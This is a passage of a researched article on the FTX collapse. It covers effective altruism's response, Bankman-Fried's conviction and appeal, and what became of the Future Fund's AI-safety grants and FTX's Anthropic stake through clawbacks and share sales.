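In December the debate turned to whether effective altruism had produced Bankman-Fried or merely been deceived by him. Klein, who had been enthusiastic about the movement in 2021, published *The Big Thing Effective Altruism (Still) Gets Right*, and the critic Jennifer Szalai published *How Sam Bankman-Fried Put Effective Altruism on the Defensive*. Klein's title suggests a defence, but he also criticised the movement. *Questioning the analytical methods of Effective Altruism* (Carmichael, 2023) quotes him calling it "a bit too taken with thought experiments and toy models of the future". His example was Bankman-Fried's statement that he would repeatedly play double or nothing with the Earth's whole population, at odds of 51 to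 49.

The bet worried people because somebody who cares only about expected value should keep playing, even though repeated rounds would almost certainly kill everyone. Each round gives a 51 per cent chance of doubling the population and a 49 per cent chance of wiping it out, so each round multiplies the expected population by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected population has risen by about 22 per cent (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22), but the chance that anybody is still alive is 0.51¹⁰, or roughly 1 in 840.

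Almost nobody thinks this is a good bet, and most effective altruists don't either. Carmichael reports one reply, that if Bankman-Fried had asked MacAskill whether to keep gambling until he was either bankrupt or a trillionaire, MacAskill would have begged him not to. Carmichael also quotes Karnofsky, who warned that nobody really knows what "the most good" is, and that embracing the movement's core ideas without limits would be a mistake. MacAskill told Lewis-Kraus that the movement's leaders had always emphasised acting with integrity. On this view, Bankman-Fried ignored the movement's stated principles.

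In *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, Dylan Matthews (2022) blamed "profound philosophical errors" for enabling the collapse. He was writing for Vox, one of the outlets with a grant from Bankman-Fried. Carmichael explains how such an error might work. The person doing an expected-value calculation supplies both the probabilities and the values. If he likes risk, he can overstate the gains, understate the losses, and end up with a respectable-looking argument for what he already wanted to do. This is plausible, since in 2018 Bankman-Fried had counted missing cryptocurrency as 80 per cent present.

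Bankman-Fried's taste for bad odds explains only part of what he did, because he also took other people's money and told them it was safe. To blame the philosophy for that, a critic has to argue that judging acts by their consequences makes lying and stealing easier to excuse, and there is little evidence for this. He may have reasoned his way to taking the money, or he may have been covering a shortfall, as embezzlers with no philosophy do.

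The evidence about the movement's leaders is better. Lewis-Kraus returned to the subject in The New Yorker in December, quoting messages from a private Slack group where senior effective altruists discussed threats to the movement's reputation. In July 2022 one member passed on a remark from somebody in government who had been investigating a person for a crime and was surprised to find that the person had ties to effective altruism. The member took the person to be Bankman-Fried, and added that in some circles he had a reputation as "someone who regularly breaks laws to make money". The member admitted having no data and raised the matter as a public relations problem.

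The report that Bankman-Fried habitually broke the law was second-hand and vague, and prominent people attract a lot of accusations. Neither it nor the 2018 walkout at Alameda was a warning about customers' deposits. Falltide's *Affected Altruism*, drawing on Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried, recounts that one departing Alameda manager said there was "no smoking gun" and another spoke of "one hundred small things". But a report that a movement's largest new donor habitually breaks the law is a reason to find out whether he does, and not just to wonder how it will look. Lewis-Kraus thought that the leaders had behaved "more or less normally", much like the venture capitalists who also trusted Bankman-Fried, and that their mistake was to believe they were exceptional. He argued that they had let Bankman-Fried understand that they would overlook his conduct as long as his ideals and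 his money suited them.

Other critics focused less on what anyone knew than on who had power. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò and Stein predicted in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* that without a change of course the movement would become "a lab and playground for wealthy donors". A writer for the New Statesman (2023) mostly blamed the corrupting influence of money, and thought that telling people to do good by getting rich had predictable consequences. Kulish's findings support this criticism better than any theory about expected value does. A foundation with outside directors and its own endowment could not have prevented the fraud at FTX, but it would have left the charities less exposed.

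The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, agreed that longtermists had enriched themselves without asking where their donors' wealth came from. She identified about $7 million in grants beyond those Kulish had listed, for fellowships, prizes and the like at organisations with ties to MacAskill. But she called this criticism "desperately incomplete", because she thought the failure to ask came from the philosophy itself. Effective altruists, she argued, compare separate interventions by how much wellbeing each produces, as if from a point of view outside any society. It is easy to score a bed net this way but not an unjust institution, because understanding an institution takes history and politics. So the movement leaves existing economic arrangements alone, which makes it attractive to people who have benefited from them.

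Some effective altruists reply that they could in principle evaluate political movements too. Crary rejects this because she thinks the detached viewpoint would prevent them from recognising the injustice. That seems too strong, since people have campaigned against slavery and factory farming because of how much suffering they cause. Her account of why billionaires like the movement is more plausible, but it would be just as plausible if Bankman-Fried had been honest, so FTX's collapse does little to confirm it. Her deeper objection is to longtermism's claim that adding happy people makes the world better, and fraud has no bearing on that claim.

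Most of the public took no part in this argument. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, surveyed Americans before and after the collapse and found that most had never heard of effective altruism. Of 233 respondents who had, 13, or about 6 per cent, mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had first come across it. They made up 1.1 per cent of everyone surveyed. An open question like this will miss people who knew about the connection but didn't think to mention it. Attitudes among people who knew of the movement stayed positive on the whole. They seemed to be worse among those who had also heard of FTX, but the size of the difference is very uncertain because there were so few people.

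### The criminal case

On 2 November 2023, a year to the day after CoinDesk's report, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts. The Straits Times' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026) describes them as fraud, embezzlement and criminal conspiracy. In 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand, and refused to give him credit for the chance that some people would get their money back.

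Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that Kaplan should have let him show the jury that his investments were sound and that people would be repaid in time. On 12 June 2026 a federal appeals court in Manhattan rejected this argument and upheld the conviction. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the judges' reasoning that the fraud was complete as soon as he moved customers' money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". This was Sorkin's point about the bank teller, and it is incompatible with Bankman-Fried's account to Yaffe-Bellany that what he had done wrong was misjudge a risk.

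A judge had already refused Bankman-Fried a new trial. Bankman-Fried applied to President Trump for a pardon in the same week as the ruling (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026).

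## The money for AI risk and what became of it

Bankman-Fried's conviction left open what would happen to the money he had put into AI. The FTX Future Fund had made grants, most of them small, to researchers and nonprofits, and FTX had paid $500 million for a stake in Anthropic, a company that builds advanced AI systems and studies how to keep them from doing harm. In December 2022 The Times added the grants and the investment together, and anyone who saw only the total would have thought AI safety had lost far more than it had.

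### How the Future Fund gave money away

The fund launched at the end of February 2022. In its announcement, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the team said it planned to give at least $100 million that year and could "in principle" manage up to $1 billion. It wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The safe development of AI came first on its list of interests, ahead of pandemics, economic growth and relations between the great powers.

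Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, described three ways of choosing what to fund. One was an open call, in which anyone could apply for three weeks. More than 1,700 applications came in, and the fund accepted 4 per cent of them. Another was regranting. More than 100 people outside the staff received budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to give away, and the staff usually approved their choices within 72 hours, after checking mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. The staff also picked some grants themselves. By mid-June the fund had agreed to the following (the figures are rounded, so they don't add up exactly):

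| How chosen | All grants and investments | Total | For AI | Total for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M |
| Staff | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M |
| All | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

AI received more grants than any other area but only 15 per cent of the money. Effective altruism itself got $34 million and biological risks got $30 million. AI's small share is surprising because MacAskill, who advised the fund, thought that most existential risk came from AI. A likely reason is that few AI safety groups were big enough to use millions of dollars, so the fund put much of its effort into bringing people into the field. It paid more than 20 university students between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mostly on AI safety. Another grant, of up to $490,000, was for a nine-week course for up to 100 students.

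The biggest AI grant made through regranting was $5 million to Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Ought hoped to learn how people could supervise AI by checking the steps of its work as well as the result. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, applied through the open call and got $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. AI Impacts got up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that asked AI experts when machines would outperform humans. Another $50,000 went to prizes for detecting "trojans", hidden triggers that make a neural network suddenly change its behaviour.

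The fund paid regrantors partly by the volume of grants they made, which gave them a reason to be generous. Beckstead and colleagues thought the results were good so far. They would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantors who proposed them. They reported that more than half of the regrantors had not yet made any grants.

### Promised and paid

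By 1 September the total on the fund's website had risen from $132 million to $160 million. Journalists described these totals differently. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported that the fund said it had "awarded" the $160 million. A day later, in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (2022), Kahn wrote that the fund had "pledged" it. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, wrote that the fund had "spent" the $132 million. Kulish reported a much lower figure in The Times, $90 million given away through the fund by October.

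The figures are consistent if the fund had promised $160 million and paid $90 million. It had already promised $132 million by June, so $90 million in October can hardly be a later count of promises. If so, the fund still owed about $70 million of the promised money shortly before FTX failed. This estimate is rough because Kulish's figure was uncertain and the fund may have promised more after 1 September. EA Forum's *Future Fund*, an encyclopedia-style entry, puts the fund's lifetime grants at around $100 million, which is also closer to $90 million than to $160 million.

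The fund had pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, but the organisation's trustees turned it down after due diligence. Its founder, Max Roser, told Kahn that the organisation had not received any of the money and would not.

Korbinian Kettnaker started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 Future Fund grant for his fees and living costs. The grant had not arrived by November. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding, but he couldn't, and he left the day after the deadline. Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities who had been awarded more than $100,000 each, and over $13 million in announced grants to university projects.

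### The $530 million headline

The Times's report on AI funding was The New York Times' *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I.* According to the line under the headline, Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had "spent more than $530 million to battle what they saw as the dangers" of AI. A summary by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, has a more careful version, in which they had "given or promised" the money to over 70 AI-related organisations. It also gives the main amounts:

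- Anthropic received $500 million, or about 94 per cent of the total.
- The Future Fund set aside $30 million for AI safety, or about 6 per cent. This included $1.5 million for Cornell and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

The $30 million is plausible, since the fund had agreed to $20 million of AI grants by June and kept making grants through the summer. Without Anthropic, the average organisation received about $430,000, far less than the $7.6 million that dividing $530 million among 70 organisations suggests.

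A funder's bankruptcy also affects the two kinds of money differently. FTX had already paid for its shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic kept the cash when FTX went bankrupt. The shares passed to the bankruptcy estate (the company's remaining assets, run for the benefit of its creditors), which could sell them. Undoing the purchase would have been difficult, because FTX had received something valuable in exchange. Anthropic did lose an investor who might have put in more. Bankman-Fried had led its $580 million funding round, so FTX had provided most of that money.

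An FTX grant that hasn't been paid probably never will be, and the estate may try to claw back one that has, since FTX got nothing in return for it. So at most about $30 million of the $530 million was exposed to the failures that worried grantees in December 2022.

The headline figure is therefore a misleading measure of what AI safety stood to lose. Even DeepLearning.AI, which listed the $500 million for Anthropic separately, told its readers that "much of that money may have to be returned". The Times evidently gave the breakdown in the article, so a careful reader could have subtracted the Anthropic investment. Reporting that investment was also reasonable, since it was by far Bankman-Fried's largest in AI. But "spent to battle the dangers" is an odd way to describe buying shares in a company, particularly one that was building powerful AI as well as studying its risks.

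The $30 million also leaves out future grants, which were probably a bigger loss. If the fund had ever given $1 billion in a year and AI had kept its 15 per cent share, the field would have received $150 million that year. Open Philanthropy's $260 million for AI risk was its total over several years. Kahn also worried that AI safety's ties to effective altruism would put talented students off the field after the scandal. Some researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as racist software and wrongful arrests, would have been content to see the money go elsewhere. Kahn had some sympathy with them and doubted that dangerous AI was imminent, but did not want to find out too late that nobody had prepared for it.

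### Clawbacks

In February 2023 FTX's new management asked people who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month, and threatened legal action against those who didn't. Howcroft reported that payments made within 90 days of a bankruptcy filing could be clawed back. One American student was trying to return a grant of more than $150,000. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, had heard from about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million. None had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait and see. The Logic reported that the University of Toronto was preparing to return nearly US$500,000 it had received for a platform that collects academics' forecasts.

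The 90-day rule didn't protect everyone who had been paid earlier. In October 2023 FTX asked the bankruptcy court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, over at least $6.5 million it had received in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The payments ran from May to September, but the 90-day period before the bankruptcy started only on 13 August. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) quotes FTX's complaint that the center had refused to account for the money voluntarily. The motion sought only information, and FTX did not accuse the center of taking part in the fraud. The sum was large for the field, more than a fifth of the $30 million The Times had counted.

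The best-documented repayment came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other projects. In *EV updates*, Robinson (2023) announced that the charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American charity owed about $22.5 million of this and the British one about $4.2 million.

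Effective Ventures kept about $2.7 million in gifts from 2018 and 2019. In *Habryka's quick takes*, a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought the 2018 gifts would have been harder to recover, partly because they were more than four years old when FTX failed. The commenter also found the court papers somewhat reassuring for small grantees, because they described it as uneconomical to sue many of the people to whom Effective Ventures had passed money. Most of the American charity's money was meant for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, so this settlement mainly reversed grants for building the movement and advising donors, and had little to do with AI research.

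Effective Ventures also hired a law firm, Mintz, to investigate its relationship with FTX. After dozens of interviews, Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Jason Halperin, the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, publicly confirmed this. Robinson did not publish the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, and acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern. The finding doesn't settle whether the movement's leaders should have acted on the warnings they did have. Robinson announced at the same time that the projects would become independent organisations, partly because the collapse had made the drawbacks of keeping them together clearer.

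### The Anthropic shares

The estate made a large profit on Anthropic, though the stake sold for less than first expected. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) reported in February that FTX had invested when Anthropic was valued at $3.4 billion, and that the stake might now fetch well over $2 billion. In March the estate agreed to sell most of the shares for $884 million. CNBC's *FTX estate sells majority stake in startup Anthropic for $884 million* (2024) identified the largest buyer as a group aligned with Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of the United Arab Emirates. Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's old employer, also bought shares. At the end of May the estate agreed to sell the rest for $452.2 million, according to a court filing reported by BeInCrypto.

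The sales raised about $1.34 billion in total, which was 2.7 times what FTX had paid and about a sixth of the $8 billion that Judge Kaplan said customers had lost. Fortune (2025) listed the March sale among the reasons the estate could repay far more than it first expected, along with the discovery of missing assets and a recovery in cryptocurrency prices. Customers still missed out on that recovery because the estate valued their holdings at the prices of 11 November 2022.

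Most of the later gain on the shares went to the buyers. In November 2026, with Anthropic about to go public, Grigera Naón (2026) reported on their potential gains in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. The $35 billion would be about 26 times what the estate had received. The estate could have made far more by waiting, but its job was to repay people who had already been without their money for more than a year.

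### The funding link in politics

Three years after the collapse, Bankman-Fried's donations became part of an argument about whether Americans' distrust of AI is genuine. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed that distrust on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires. He cited polling in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States, and attributed the American result to "propaganda money" (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

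Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Bankman-Fried. She put their combined spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion and called the result a top-down movement.

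Bankman-Fried's part in this was small. The Future Fund's $30 million for AI safety would be about 3 per cent of $1 billion, some of it was probably never paid, and the grants stopped in 2022. He counts as one of the main funders only if the Anthropic investment is added, as The Times did. Weiss-Blatt herself named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor. Mentioning him makes the whole network sound disreputable but does little to explain where the money came from.

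Open Philanthropy replied that AI could greatly speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", which leaders across the political spectrum recognised. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers these billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors can't have caused most of the distrust. The gap between China and the United States doesn't show that they did, since the two countries differ in many other ways that could affect opinions of AI.

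Weiss-Blatt's point about the small number of donors is stronger. Adelstein answered that the groups on her map are separate and don't necessarily coordinate, but separate groups can still depend on the same few people, as the Future Fund's grantees discovered in 2022. He also argued that a risk is no less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. That is a good reply to Sacks, but those few donors still have a lot of influence over which AI work gets done.
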